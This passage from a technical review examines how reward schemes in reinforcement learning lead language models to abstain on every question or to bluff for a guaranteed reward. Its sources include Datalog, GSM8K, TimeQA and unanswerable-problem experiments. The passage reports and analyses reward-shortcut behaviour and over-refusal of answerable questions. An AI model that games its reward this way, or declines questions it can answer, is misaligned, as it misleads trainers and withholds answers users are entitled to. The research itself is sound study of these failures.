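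The anchor does little to prevent the collapse, because its penalty for total abstention is small. In the example, going from an answer rate of 88% to zero adds 2.1 to the divergence. At β = 0.01, that is a penalty of 0.02 points, while the model avoids losing 0.77 points of reward. β would have to be about 0.36 for the penalty to outweigh this gain, but Che and colleagues put the usual range at 0.001 to 0.05. They derive that swapping the two distributions in the divergence would make the penalty for total abstention infinite and keep the answer rate above a floor proportional to β, but they did not test this on a language model. The effect of an entropy bonus, which rewards variety in the outputs, vanishes at an answer rate of zero, as do the other forces.

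A collapse is also easy to miss, because the average reward starts below zero and rises to zero as the model stops answering. The training curve looks like progress, and the problem is visible only in the answer rate.

### Tests on language models

Che and colleagues trained all the weights of Qwen2.5 1.5B on short factual questions. They mixed questions the model usually got right with enough hard ones that answering every question would lose points. The model's first token had to be one of two designated tokens, one for answering and one for refusing, so they could directly read the probability that it would answer. They used RLOO, which compares each rollout's reward with the mean reward of the others in its group and, like Dr. GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation.

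They then tracked 500 new questions of the easier kind. In all three runs, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge.

A control run used the same questions, random choices and anchor as the collapsed run, but removed the reward signal from the hard questions. The median stayed at 1.000 throughout in all three paired runs, which is strong evidence that losses on hard questions had caused the model to stop answering easy ones. At the end of the collapsed run, the reward gradient was exactly 0 and the anchor's gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the control's reward gradient was 108. An exact zero is expected if no rollout in the batch answered, so it confirms that learning had stopped but provides little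 evidence about the precise formula.

The 7-billion-parameter model started out more cautious. Given the option to abstain, it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer, compared with 91% without the option. It still collapsed by step 10 and stayed at an answer rate near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,300 and 7,900 it recovered, ending with a median answer probability of 1.0 and a mean of 0.65. Its control run rose to 0.93 in the first ten steps. The recovery fits the theory, in which the collapsed state is very slow to leave but not permanent. However, this is only one run, and the theory is of little use for predicting when a model will recover. In simulations, the time to recover varied by more than five orders of magnitude as the penalty changed by about two points.

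The first-token gate makes the model decide before doing any working, so these experiments are clean but unlike ordinary use. Che and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test abstentions in free text, that both models come from one family, and that they built the training mixtures to satisfy the first condition. Their proofs also assume that the content of answers and refusals depends on separate parameters, which isn't true of a real transformer. In the GSM8K runs, which partly fill one of these gaps, the model wrote "I don't know" on its final line and still collapsed at the highest penalty.

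### When division replaces the penalty with 1

RLOO preserves the size of the penalty, but standard GRPO cancels it in any group with only two different rewards, as it does the abstention credit. If a group of eight contains seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer's advantage is −√7, or about −2.65, for any λ. If the single answer is correct instead, its advantage is about +2.65. In a group of *G* rollouts with *G* − 1 abstentions, the two values are ±√(*G* − 1).

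A correct answer therefore pushes the policy towards answering as strongly as a wrong answer pushes it away, as if λ were 1. The average push favours answering when *p* is above 0.5, whatever threshold the designer chose. With λ = 4.5, for example, the intended threshold is 0.82, but once answers are rare, training encourages the model to answer questions it gets right 60% or 70% of the time, even though these answers lose points on average.

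This happens when groups average well below one answer each. When groups contain many answers, their rewards carry information about λ again, and the push changes sign near the intended threshold. For a question with a success rate between 0.5 and 0.82, training therefore discourages answering when answers are common and encourages it when they are rare. If the question has its own gate, the answer rate settles on the order of one answer per group, so it depends on the group size.

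As abstentions spread, division makes a mild scheme stricter and a severe one more lenient. For example, a credit of 0.01 acted like a threshold of about 0.22 in the earlier groups with two abstentions and six answers, but it acts like a threshold of 0.5 when seven of eight rollouts abstain.

Che and colleagues checked these predictions by training only a four-parameter gate on top of a frozen model, with groups of 64 and 256 rollouts and penalties of 1, 4 and 9. When answers were rare, the push was the same for all three penalties. The answer rate at which the behaviour changed fell by a factor of 3.79 when the group size rose fourfold, close to the predicted factor of 4. This supports the algebra, but the gate has the form the theory assumes, and whether a fully trained model shifts to a threshold of 0.5 remains untested.

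Some training systems discard groups whose rewards are all equal and sample new ones. Che and colleagues prove that this cannot prevent the collapse. Resampling makes each step larger, but each step then needs more rollouts, and the expected effect of the reward per rollout stays the same. The anchor acts only once per step, so its effect per rollout shrinks.

### Why some three-value runs do not collapse

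Wei and colleagues trained with rewards of (1, 0, −1), and their model did not end up always abstaining. Che and colleagues give three reasons why this need not contradict their theory. First, the penalty was already 1, so division could not change it. Second, curated questions or retrieved documents may make answering every question earn more on average than abstaining. Third, if answering every question does not earn more, a rising average reward may mean only that the model is abstaining more.

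The second reason holds for the runs with web pages, where the binary-reward model was right more often than wrong, but not for Llama answering from memory. There the binary-reward version was wrong more often than right, so answering everything would lose points. Yet the three-value version earned about 0.22 points per question on average, so its score was not slowly approaching zero. Unless the training questions were much easier than the test questions, one of the other conditions must have failed. The most likely one is the shared readout with a limited range, since a model that abstains in free text does not have to rely on one.

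The first condition also becomes harder to meet as models improve. Most models scored below zero on AA-Omniscience when it launched, and Che and colleagues take this as a sign that training with λ = 1 would push such models towards abstaining. On the later version of the benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon both get more than half of the questions right, so answering everything would gain them points with λ = 1 but lose them points with λ = 9.

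### A race between improvement and collapse

The GSM8K run at 1.25λ* suggests that a model can escape collapse by improving quickly enough. Bottman and Oblomkov examined this more closely with logic problems in Datalog, a language of facts and rules. For example, the goal C is derivable from the facts A and B and a rule that A and B imply C. The model must either answer "derivable" and give a proof, or answer "underivable" and list everything that follows from the facts and rules, and a program can check either response.

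The reward has a deliberate loophole. It gives 1 for a valid proof, *r* for a valid list and *b* = 0.6 for claiming "derivable" without a valid proof. When the goal cannot be derived, this bluff always gets 0.6, while an honest attempt gets *r* only if the list is right. As in abstention training, one response has a guaranteed reward and the other is rewarded only if it is correct, but here the guaranteed reward goes to an undesirable response instead of "I don't know".

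To separate improvement from the size of the reward, they ran a control with random pay. It paid *r* for any "underivable" verdict with a probability equal to the starting model's success rate, whether or not the list was valid. At the start, both rewards paid honest attempts the same amount on average, but only the checked reward paid more as the lists improved. The table gives the share of underivable goals that the model called underivable at the end of training:

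| Proof depth | *pr*/*b* at start | Checked reward | Random pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 0.80 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 levels | 0.93 | 76% and 35% | 0% |
| 2 levels | 0.95 | 68–85% (four runs) | 0–1% (four runs) |
| 2 levels | 1.07 | 94% and 96% | 87% |
| 3 levels | 0.92 | 20–47% (three runs) | at most 0.2% (three runs) |

In the four checked runs at 0.95, the share of responses that were attempts first fell to between 6% and 48%. It then recovered as the model's success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised *pr*/*b* to about 1.06. At 0.80, attempts stopped before the model had improved enough. By the end of the runs at 0.95, attempts were valid 12 percentage points more often than the starting model's. About 11 of those points came from better lists and one from choosing easier goals.

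This is good causal evidence that checking the attempts slightly lowers the point at which a run collapses. Bottman and Oblomkov also fitted a model of the race and recorded its forecast for the three-level runs at 0.92 before those runs finished. The model predicted that each checked run had a 4–13% chance of recovering within 160 steps, and none did. They suggest that the same race explains why over-abstention in the puzzle runs of Mohamadi and colleagues was temporary at λ = 10 and permanent at λ = 20. This is a conjecture, because they did not test random rewards with an abstention reward.

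The collapsed Datalog models still distinguished derivable from underivable goals internally. A linear classifier fitted to the original model's activations ranked a derivable goal above an underivable one 92–99% of the time when applied to the collapsed two-level models. This resembles the forced answers in Che and colleagues' experiments, where the model kept the knowledge but no longer used it.

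### When the sure response is sometimes right

The simple comparison leaves out questions on which the sure response is correct. Some goals are derivable, and training the model to say "derivable" on those also makes it more likely to say it on goals that are not.

Bottman and Oblomkov add this influence as a term κ. An update then favours honest attempts when *pr*/*b* is above 1 + κ, with *p* weighted towards the questions on which the model still gives both verdicts. This term depends on how many questions of each kind are still undecided, how much reward each kind gives, and how far an update on one kind moves the verdict on the other. They measured the last of these from the gradients and found values of 0.89 to 1.03, where 1 means that an update moves the verdict equally on both kinds. The verdict in these models therefore behaved almost like a single shared setting, much like the common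 offset in the gate model of Che and colleagues.

The term κ starts large and shrinks as the model's behavior stabilizes on the questions where the sure response is right. A run with *pr*/*b* slightly above 1 may therefore move in the wrong direction at first and recover later.

Their experiments on code show this. Two fine-tuned models, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B and Phi-3.5-mini, judged Python functions, half of which contained a bug. The reward for answering "correct" was 0.3 whether or not the function had a bug, and the reward for answering "buggy" was *r* if the model gave an input on which the function failed. The simple threshold is 1, but κ raises the starting threshold to about 2.1. At *pr*/*b* = 1.25, the share of bugs that Qwen2.5-Coder caught fell from 66% to 0% by step 30 and recovered to only 39% by step 100. When they trained it on buggy functions alone, which removes κ, it caught 92%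 of bugs after ten steps but was calling every correct function buggy by step 30.

Paying too much for the honest verdict has a similar effect, even when the training set includes correct functions:

| Model | *pr*/*b* | Bugs caught | Correct functions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | before training | 66% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 2 | 74% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 3 | 93% | 45% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | before training | 65% | 74% |
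| Phi-3.5-mini | 2 | 66% | 78% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | 87% | 52% |

Bottman and Oblomkov had predicted from the gradients of the starting models that this harm would begin at about 2.2. The runs at 2 and 3 are consistent with that prediction, although there is only one run per setting. Averaged over the two kinds of function, both models were less accurate at 3 than at 2.

GSM8K has no questions whose correct answer is "I don't know", so κ is zero. A training set that mixed solvable and unanswerable problems, and accepted the same phrase for both, would have a positive κ. By this account, a model that learned to say the phrase on unanswerable problems would also say it more often on solvable ones, especially early in training. None of the three papers tests this.

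### Paying generously first

Because of this race, a developer could start training with a high reward for checked attempts, so that the model improves while it is still making them. The developer could then switch to the lower reward they want once the model's current success rate *p* is high enough for *pr*/*b* to exceed 1 at that reward.

On the two-level Datalog problems, Bottman and Oblomkov trained for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then lowered the reward to a level that would have given a ratio of 0.95 for the original model. Because the success rate had risen to 0.866, the actual ratio was 1.06. After the cut, the model gave the honest verdict on 89–99% of underivable goals, without the deep dip seen in runs that used the low reward from the start. When the first, generous phase used random rewards, the success rate did not rise, and the share of honest verdicts on these goals fell to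 29% after the cut before ending at 83%.

The result was stronger on the three-level problems. The first phase on these problems rewarded only valid proofs and lists, and it raised the success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. At the reward that corresponds to 0.92 for the original model, all three runs then stayed at or above 67% and ended at 78–82%, compared with 20–47% without the first phase. All three started from the same pretrained copy, so they can't be used to measure how much the first phase varies.

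KARL similarly uses two stages, the first of which delays the pressure to abstain. The Datalog work adds a rule for when to change the reward. For abstention, the rule would be to start with a small λ and raise it only as long as λ/(1 + λ) stays below the model's accuracy when answering. At the 79% accuracy that the GSM8K model reached, λ could rise to about 3.8. A penalty of 9.4 would need 90% accuracy, which this model could reach only by improving further or by first learning to decline the problems it usually gets wrong. The schedule would help keep the model answering, but would not by itself teach it which questions to decline. Bottman and Oblomkov have not tried this schedule with abstention rewards.

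### Keeping rare successes influential

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, change the objective instead of the schedule. They use the scheme (1, *a*, 0), in which *a* can also reward other safe behaviour, such as undoing changes to a database. They prove that when one outcome becomes nearly certain, the gradient of the average reward shrinks in proportion to the total probability of the other outcomes.

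The useful range of credits can be narrow. In a small maze game, the player can solve the maze within 50 moves or walk to a safe square that is much easier to reach. When trained with RLOO, the player stopped going to the safe square if the credit for it was 0.1. At 0.2 the player still had some success but soon stopped improving, and at 0.3 or above it always went to the safe square. Arora and colleagues observed that RLOO learned something useful when the credit was below the player's success rate. This condition is equivalent to *pr*/*b* being above 1 when *b* = *a* and *r* = 1.

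Their method, GracefulRL, maximizes

(1 − *a*) × log P(correct) + *a* × log P(correct or abstaining)

The logarithm gives rare successes more weight. In a group of 64 rollouts where *a* = 0.5 and every rollout either answers correctly or abstains, eight correct answers together push about seven times as hard as one under ordinary mean-centred rewards. Under GracefulRL, the total push is about the same in both cases, so questions that the model seldom solves keep their influence.

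This also changes the best policy, an effect Arora and colleagues do not discuss. If training can change only how often the model answers a question, the objective is highest when the model always answers if *p* is at least *a*, and otherwise answers (1 − *a*)/(1 − *p*) of the time. With *a* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.2, the model would answer 62.5% of the time, whereas the policy that earns the most points would never answer. In practice, a group with no correct answer contributes only the second term, which favours abstaining, so a trained model should abstain more often than this formula implies.

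The proof that the gradient does not vanish also relies on exact probabilities, but in training, the method can reinforce a success only if one appears among the rollouts. If successes are much rarer than one per group, the average update towards them shrinks again. This fits the maze results, which improved with more rollouts per question, particularly at high credits.

With a credit of 0.4, Qwen3 1.7B trained with RLOO on maths problems ended up abstaining on the entire training set, whereas with GracefulRL it got 21% right and abstained on 58%. Arora and colleagues mixed five credits while training a 4-billion-parameter model and used the prompt to tell it how cautious to be, from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing". On AIME problems, moving from the boldest prompt to the most cautious one cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and correct answers by only 3.1 percentage points.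 The model avoided more than 20 errors for each correct answer lost, a far better ratio than most of the fixed schemes achieved, although it got most AIME problems wrong with the boldest prompt and so had many errors to remove.

Arora and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to play Minesweeper, where the safe outcome is to end the game without hitting a mine or clearing the board. With no credit for this outcome, the model won 67.4% of games and hit a mine in 17.0%. With a credit of 0.25, it won slightly fewer games, 66.0%, but with a credit of 0.5, it won 77.4% and hit a mine in 6.0%. The researchers suggest that cautious play leads to boards that are easier to finish, which would explain the increase in wins. When trained using RLOO with the same 0.5 credit, the model never won and never hit a mine.

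### Agreement and untested predictions

For abstention rewards, the three accounts use the same inequality to describe when a run risks ending with one response to everything. Che and colleagues' condition is that answering every question loses points, Bottman and Oblomkov's is that *pr*/*b* is below 1, and Arora and colleagues observe the problem when the credit exceeds the success rate. The experiments also show that a model can stop answering questions it still knows the answers to, and that the reward then does little to make it start again.

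However, the inequality shows only that a run is at risk of ending this way. The puzzle model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained at λ = 10 recovered by answering the easier puzzles, even though their unpenalized model would have lost points at that penalty by answering everything.

Accounts differ on whether models recover after a collapse. Che and colleagues expect a very late recovery even if the model's knowledge does not change, and their 7B run recovered after thousands of steps. Bottman and Oblomkov describe the collapses in their runs as apparently permanent, but those runs lasted at most 200 steps. Neither set of runs is enough to establish how often models recover.

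The largest models in these experiments have 7 billion parameters, and each setting at that size was run only once. If larger models are more accurate, they should tolerate harsher penalties, since λ* grows quickly with accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time on its training questions should keep answering at penalties up to 19. This would be easy to check by measuring *p* and the answer rate.

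The effect of dividing by the standard deviation is more uncertain. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that division would lower the collapse point on the two-level Datalog problems from *pr*/*b* = 1 to about 0.77. Like the result of Che and colleagues, this implies that division weakens a severe scheme, but Bottman and Oblomkov did not train with division. Many developers use the standard form of GRPO, which includes it, so this prediction matters more for practice than the exact speed of a collapse. No one has tested any of the three accounts on a large model that reasons at length before deciding whether to answer. Such a model can base its decision on its own working, so it may separate easy questions from hard ones better than a first-token gate can.

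## When Unknown is the correct answer

Most of the experiments so far used questions that had an answer. Other tasks include some questions that the given information does not settle, for which "Unknown" is correct. The reward is harder to design for these tasks because "Unknown" can be a correct solution to one question and an abstention on another.

### One item for each label

Datasets such as FOLIO and ProofWriter present a set of premises and a claim, and the model must decide whether the claim is True, False or Unknown. FOLIO pairs problems in ordinary English with formulas in first-order logic. ProofWriter uses simple facts and rules from which conclusions follow in steps. A small problem of this kind might have four premises:

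- Every baker in the village gets up early.
- Nobody who gets up early works at the nightclub.
- Mara is a baker in the village.
- Tom gets up early.

"Mara gets up early" is True because the premises imply it. "Mara works at the nightclub" is False because they imply the opposite. "Tom is a baker in the village" is Unknown. All the bakers get up early, but other people may too, so the premises imply neither the claim nor its opposite.

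These labels depend only on the premises, so a model's failure to work out a claim about Mara does not justify the answer "Unknown".

### What credit for a mistaken "Unknown" does

Suppose the correct label earns 1 and a wrong label earns 0, except that "Unknown" earns *u* when the correct label is True or False. A developer might set *u* above 0 because wrongly answering "Unknown" seems less harmful than making a false claim.

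| Model's answer | Correct label: True | Correct label: False | Correct label: Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| False | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Unknown | *u* | *u* | 1 |

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to True, 0.2 to False and 0.3 to Unknown. Answering "True" earns 0.5 on average. If "Unknown" earns partial credit *u* when the correct label is True or False, answering "Unknown" earns 0.3 + 0.7*u* on average. This is more than 0.5 when *u* is above about 0.29, so the model does best by answering "Unknown" even though it assigns True a higher probability. With *u* = 0.5, "Unknown" earns 0.65 on average, although the model assigns a 70% probability to the premises settling the question.

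"Unknown" earns more on average than "True" when *u* is above (*q*ₜ − *q*ᵤ)/(1 − *q*ᵤ), where *q*ₜ and *q*ᵤ are the model's probabilities for True and Unknown. If *q*ᵤ is 0, the condition becomes *u* > *q*ₜ, the usual rule for abstaining when errors earn nothing. The credit *u* therefore works as a credit for abstaining, and any chance that Unknown is the correct label further raises the expected reward for choosing it.

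A developer can introduce this credit by accident. A scheme of (1, 0, −1) that treats every mistaken "Unknown" as an abstention is equivalent to *u* = 0.5.

On a test set with equal numbers of the three labels, a model that always answers "Unknown" scores (1 + 2*u*)/3. With *u* = 0.5, that is 0.67, more than the 0.60 scored by a model that is right 60% of the time and gets nothing for its errors. If the second model is right 60% of the time on each label, splits its errors evenly between the two wrong labels, and gets half a point for each wrong "Unknown", it also scores 0.67, no better than always answering "Unknown".

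Lowering *u* to 0.1 would fix this average but may not fix training with GRPO. If the correct label is True and a group contains only "False" and "Unknown" answers, the size of the credit cancels out, as it does for abstentions.

### Separating the label from an abstention

The simplest remedy is to set *u* to 0, so that only a match with the label earns credit. The model then maximizes its expected reward by giving the label it considers most likely, and a group in which no response matches the label has no effect on the policy. But this reward is binary, so it still rewards guessing.

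A second remedy is to add "I don't know" as a fourth response that earns a fixed credit *a*, whichever label is correct. "Unknown" would still mean that the premises neither prove nor disprove the claim. With *a* = 0.6, the model in the example would abstain, since "True" earns 0.5 on average and "Unknown" 0.3. On a balanced set, *a* has to exceed one third, the average score from random guessing.

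A grader can also require a certificate, meaning evidence that a program can check. For the claim that Tom is a baker, the model could describe two villages. In both, Tom gets up early, Mara is a baker who gets up early, and nobody works at the nightclub, but Tom is a baker in the first and a postman in the second. All four premises hold in both villages, so they can neither prove nor disprove the claim. The Datalog experiments described earlier used a similar check, because a complete list of what follows from the facts and rules describes a situation in which an underivable goal is false.

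A reasoning model cannot always certify "Unknown" by writing out example situations in full, because some sets of premises in first-order logic hold only in infinite ones. Nor can any program decide for every claim whether the premises settle it. These problems rarely arise in short puzzles about a few people. Producing a certificate also takes effort, so if only "Unknown" requires one, guessing "True" without support becomes the easier way to earn a point. A fair scheme would also require proofs for "True" and "False".

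### Proofs for two labels out of three

*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses proofs for True and False but has no certificate for Unknown. Each response argues separately about whether the claim is true, whether it is false, and whether the information is insufficient. Each of these arguments, or paths, ends in a yes-or-no verdict, and the model then gives its final label. If the model says that the premises prove or disprove the claim, it must also write a formal proof, which the proof-checking program Lean 4 accepts or rejects.

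The final label earns credit only if it matches the reference label, so *u* is 0. Each of the three paths also earns its own points for a verdict that agrees with the reference label and for consistency with the final answer. The True and False paths can earn further points for a valid proof. The Unknown path has no such reward because, as Chen and colleagues point out, two failed proofs do not show that a claim is unprovable, since the model may have written bad proofs.

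This difference does not directly disadvantage "Unknown", because the method compares each path only with the same path in other rollouts for the same question, and the resulting advantage affects only that path's text. But the method does not check the Unknown path's reasoning, so on a question whose label is Unknown, a worthless argument earns full credit if its verdict and the final label are right.

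Wrong Unknown labels could get into the training data more easily than wrong True or False labels. Chen and colleagues kept a True or False problem only if Lean accepted a proof of the label, but they kept an Unknown problem once its translation into Lean passed a formal check. For datasets without an Unknown label, they used a stronger language model to help assign one.

With Qwen3 8B, accuracy on FOLIO was 88.0% before training, 90.5% after ordinary GRPO and 94.5% with the full VeriLogic system. On ProofWriter, the figures were 85.3%, 88.0% and 96.7%. However, the full system also lets the model repair a rejected proof up to three times during testing. Without repairs, the path rewards raised average accuracy over six datasets from 92.7% to 93.7%. Training with random rewards reached 91.9%, so even the reward for the final label contributed less than one point. These accuracies combine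 all three labels, so they do not measure how well the model recognises Unknown.

When the repairs fail, the system keeps the label the model predicted instead of switching to "Unknown". This is sensible because the success rate for proofs was 42.3% at first and 76.4% after repairs, so treating every failure as "Unknown" would probably have mislabelled many questions that have a definite answer.

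### How training removes refusals, and how to restore them

Mathematics problems with missing information raise the same issue, except that the model chooses among countless possible answers rather than between True and False. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, give the example of someone who writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, and the question is which number was erased. In the original problem, the list starts at 1 and the answer is 7. Without that condition, a model with standard training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

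Both answers fit the altered problem. The numbers from 1 to 69 without 7 have the required average, and so do the numbers from 27 to 44 without 37. Those two lists would be a valid certificate for "Unknown".

Shi and colleagues used PPO to train four models on about 40,000 competition problems. With each question, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. Standard training made the models less likely to give that reply to unanswerable questions. For example, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's refusal rate on UMWP, a human-labelled set of unanswerable word problems, fell from 30% to 8%.

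They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions written by OpenAI's o3-mini. "I don't know" earned 1 on these and 0 on answerable problems, so *u* was again 0. The table compares standard training with training on the mixture:

| Model | Refusals on UMWP | Refusals on unanswerable factual questions | Correct on GSM8K | Correct on AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
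| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

Refusals returned in the three larger models. The smallest needed a larger share of unanswerable problems, and its average refusal rate jumped to about 90% when that share reached 30%. Training may again have had too few abstentions to reinforce. The losses on the AMC, an American competition, are less certain than the gains in refusals because it contributed only 40 problems.

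The number of correct answers can fall even when "I don't know" earns nothing on answerable problems. Suppose a model cannot distinguish problems altered to be unanswerable from unaltered ones, and would solve an unaltered one with probability *p*. If 10% of the training problems are unanswerable, answering earns 0.9*p* on average and "I don't know" earns 0.1, so "I don't know" earns more when *p* is below 11%. That threshold rises to 43% when 30% of the problems are unanswerable. At 50%, "I don't know" never earns less than answering. Unless the model can reliably identify unanswerable problems, their proportion therefore acts much like a credit for "I don't know".

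The results mostly agree with this. As the share rose from 0% to 50%, Qwen2.5 7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45%, and Llama's from 36% to 25%. But Qwen2.5 7B Instruct stayed between 50% and 53%, so the drop does not occur in every model.

The data also contained errors. Two of the researchers checked 300 of the problems o3-mini had altered and judged about 87% of them to be properly unanswerable. If one of the others is still solvable, training rewards the model for refusing to answer it and gives no reward for a correct solution.

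### Credit for naming what is missing

"I don't know" is more useful if the model also explains what it would need to know. On unanswerable questions, *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) gives 0.3 for "I don't know" and another 0.7 if the model correctly identifies the missing information or other obstacle. A small language model checks this by comparing the explanation with a reference. On answerable questions, a correct answer gets 1, a wrong answer gets 0 and "I don't know" gets −1.

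In the notation of the earlier table, *u* is −1, so a mistaken abstention scores worse than a wrong answer. If a model cannot solve a question but can identify missing information 80% of the time, abstaining scores an average of 0.86 when the question is unanswerable and −1 when it is answerable. Abstaining therefore has a positive expected score only if the chance that the question is unanswerable is above 54%, whereas without the penalty any chance above zero would be enough.

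*Abstain-R1*, an earlier project page by Zhai, Liang and colleagues, reports that the refusal rate reached nearly 100% in early runs, before they added the penalty. With the later paper's mixture of 30% unanswerable questions and no penalty, always replying "I don't know" earns at least 0.09 per question, while answering everything earns 0.7 times the model's accuracy on the answerable ones. A model that solves fewer than 13% of the answerable questions would therefore earn more by refusing every question.

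Liang and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B on 4,600 worked examples and then used GRPO. They tested the effect of each part on about 2,900 questions from several subjects:

| Training | Answerable: correct | Answerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: also explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
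| Fine-tuning only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| Both, no penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Both, no reward for explanations | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
| Full method | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

The penalty reduced mistaken abstentions from 36.2% to 20.4% and raised correct answers by 11 points, but it also lowered justified abstentions by 14 points. The reward for explanations had a smaller effect, raising correct explanations by about five points. Most of the skill at explaining came from the worked examples.

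Liang and colleagues conclude that their method preserves performance on answerable questions, since accuracy is 8.4 points above the untrained model's. But the model trained without unanswerable questions got 67.5% right, so learning to abstain lowered accuracy by about ten points. The model that learned to abstain still answered "I don't know" to one in five answerable questions.

### When half the questions have no answer

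Questions about dates include unanswerable cases that look almost the same as answerable ones. In TimeQA, a dataset of such questions with long background documents, one question asks who was the husband of the actress Anna Karina from 1968 to 1974, and the answer is Pierre Fabre. The same question about 1966 to 1967 has no answer, but GPT-4o replied "Pierre Fabre". In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B on worked examples, then trained it on this dataset with GRPO.

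Replying "No Answer" earned a reward of 1 if the question was unanswerable and 0 otherwise. A correct answer to an answerable question earned up to 2, partly from a word-overlap score. In the easier half of TimeQA, 12.4% of the training questions had no answer. After training on that half, the model replied "No Answer" to 38% of the unanswerable test questions and 9% of the answerable ones. Because answerable questions were far more common, about two-thirds of its abstentions were mistakes.

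Zhou and colleagues then discarded answerable questions until half the training set was unanswerable. The model trained on this set replied "No Answer" to all 2,866 test questions, and its exactly correct responses fell from 43.4% to 11.2%. They attribute this to the model learning the simple shortcut of abstaining faster than it learns temporal reasoning.

The rewards support that explanation. On the balanced set, always replying "No Answer" earns 0.5 per question. The first model's test scores imply that it earned roughly 1 point per answerable question by the end of its training, so answering everything on the balanced set would also earn about 0.5. Earlier in training, answering everything would have earned less than always replying "No Answer". The balanced set was also about a quarter of the original size, so the model had fewer questions to learn from.

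In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) describe a related failure in multi-step deduction. Their models had to derive a conclusion if the premises implied it and abstain otherwise. They found that training with GRPO, which scores only the final outcome, could collapse when negative rewards dominated the early stages. They report that their method stabilises learning and significantly improves reasoning.

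A training set that is half unanswerable does not always cause a collapse, however. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B still solved about 45% of answerable problems at that ratio, so it must have been able to distinguish many altered problems from ordinary ones.

### Missing information or surface cues?

A model could make that distinction by working out that a condition is missing, or by noticing that altered problems read oddly. Some of o3-mini's alterations are easy to spot. One replaces the set of whole numbers from 1 to 2015 with "the set of some positive integers". In another, the hands of a clock form an angle, and the question is "What is the previous angle?"

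Shi and colleagues argue that their models learned more than surface cues because the refusals carried over to other datasets. UMWP is fairly good evidence, since o3-mini did not write its problems. The factual questions from SelfAware, such as where all aliens are located, are much weaker evidence. The test used only the unanswerable ones, and all five answerable test sets were mathematical. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything outside mathematics would get a perfect refusal rate on SelfAware, and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct reached 99%.

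A model's explanations for abstaining are a better test of understanding than how often it abstains. In the *Abstain-R1* experiments, the model trained only with reinforcement learning abstained on 65.1% of unanswerable questions but correctly explained only about one in eight of those abstentions. It may have detected the problem with a question and failed to describe it in a form that the judge accepted, but the result still shows that a high refusal rate is poor evidence of understanding. With the full method, 81% of the abstentions on unanswerable questions had a correct explanation, which would be hard to achieve by relying on odd wording alone. However, the training and test explanations came from the same process, so the model may have learned which explanation usually goes with which type of question.

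The TimeQA results suggest that the skill can be very narrow. Zhou and colleagues tested their models on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset in which people wrote unanswerable questions to resemble answerable ones. The untrained model abstained on 83% of the unanswerable questions, but also on 71% of the answerable ones. After reinforcement learning on the easier TimeQA questions, it abstained on under 1% of each kind. A general ability to notice missing information should have carried over to some extent, since both tasks require judging whether a passage contains the answer.

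A more direct test would use three versions of each problem: the original, one with a necessary condition removed, and one that is still solvable but worded as awkwardly as the second. A model that relies on surface cues would abstain on the last two, while a model that detects missing information would abstain only on the second.

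## Credit for partly correct answers

The schemes so far treat every answer as either right or wrong, but on many tasks an answer can be partly correct. A program can pass 7 of its 10 tests, a letter can follow one of two instructions, a worksheet can have three of five answers right, and a formal proof can contain several valid steps before its first error. A binary reward gives each of these a score of 0. Partial credit usually gives each a score equal to the fraction of tests, instructions, answers or steps that the verifier accepts.

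The meaning of the share of correct parts depends on how the parts are related. If a task consists of five separate sums, three right answers are worth three-fifths of the total. But a program that fails three tests may have the right method and an error in one line, or it may use a method that can never work.

Partial credit also brings back the answering threshold. If a policy can always earn 0.5 points with a half-correct output, that output has the same effect as a credit of 0.5 for abstaining. It discourages the policy from attempting a complete answer when the attempt has less than a 50% chance of success and would earn nothing if it failed.

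Partial credit is attractive because it provides a signal where a binary reward provides none. If a policy meets each of two constraints 5% of the time, independently, it meets both in one output out of 400. Only about 2% of groups of eight outputs then contain a full success, and the binary reward has no effect on the other groups. But 56% of groups contain an output that meets at least one constraint, and training can reinforce these outputs if each constraint earns half a point. However, reinforcing them may not lead to outputs that meet both constraints.

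### Half a point for each of two constraints

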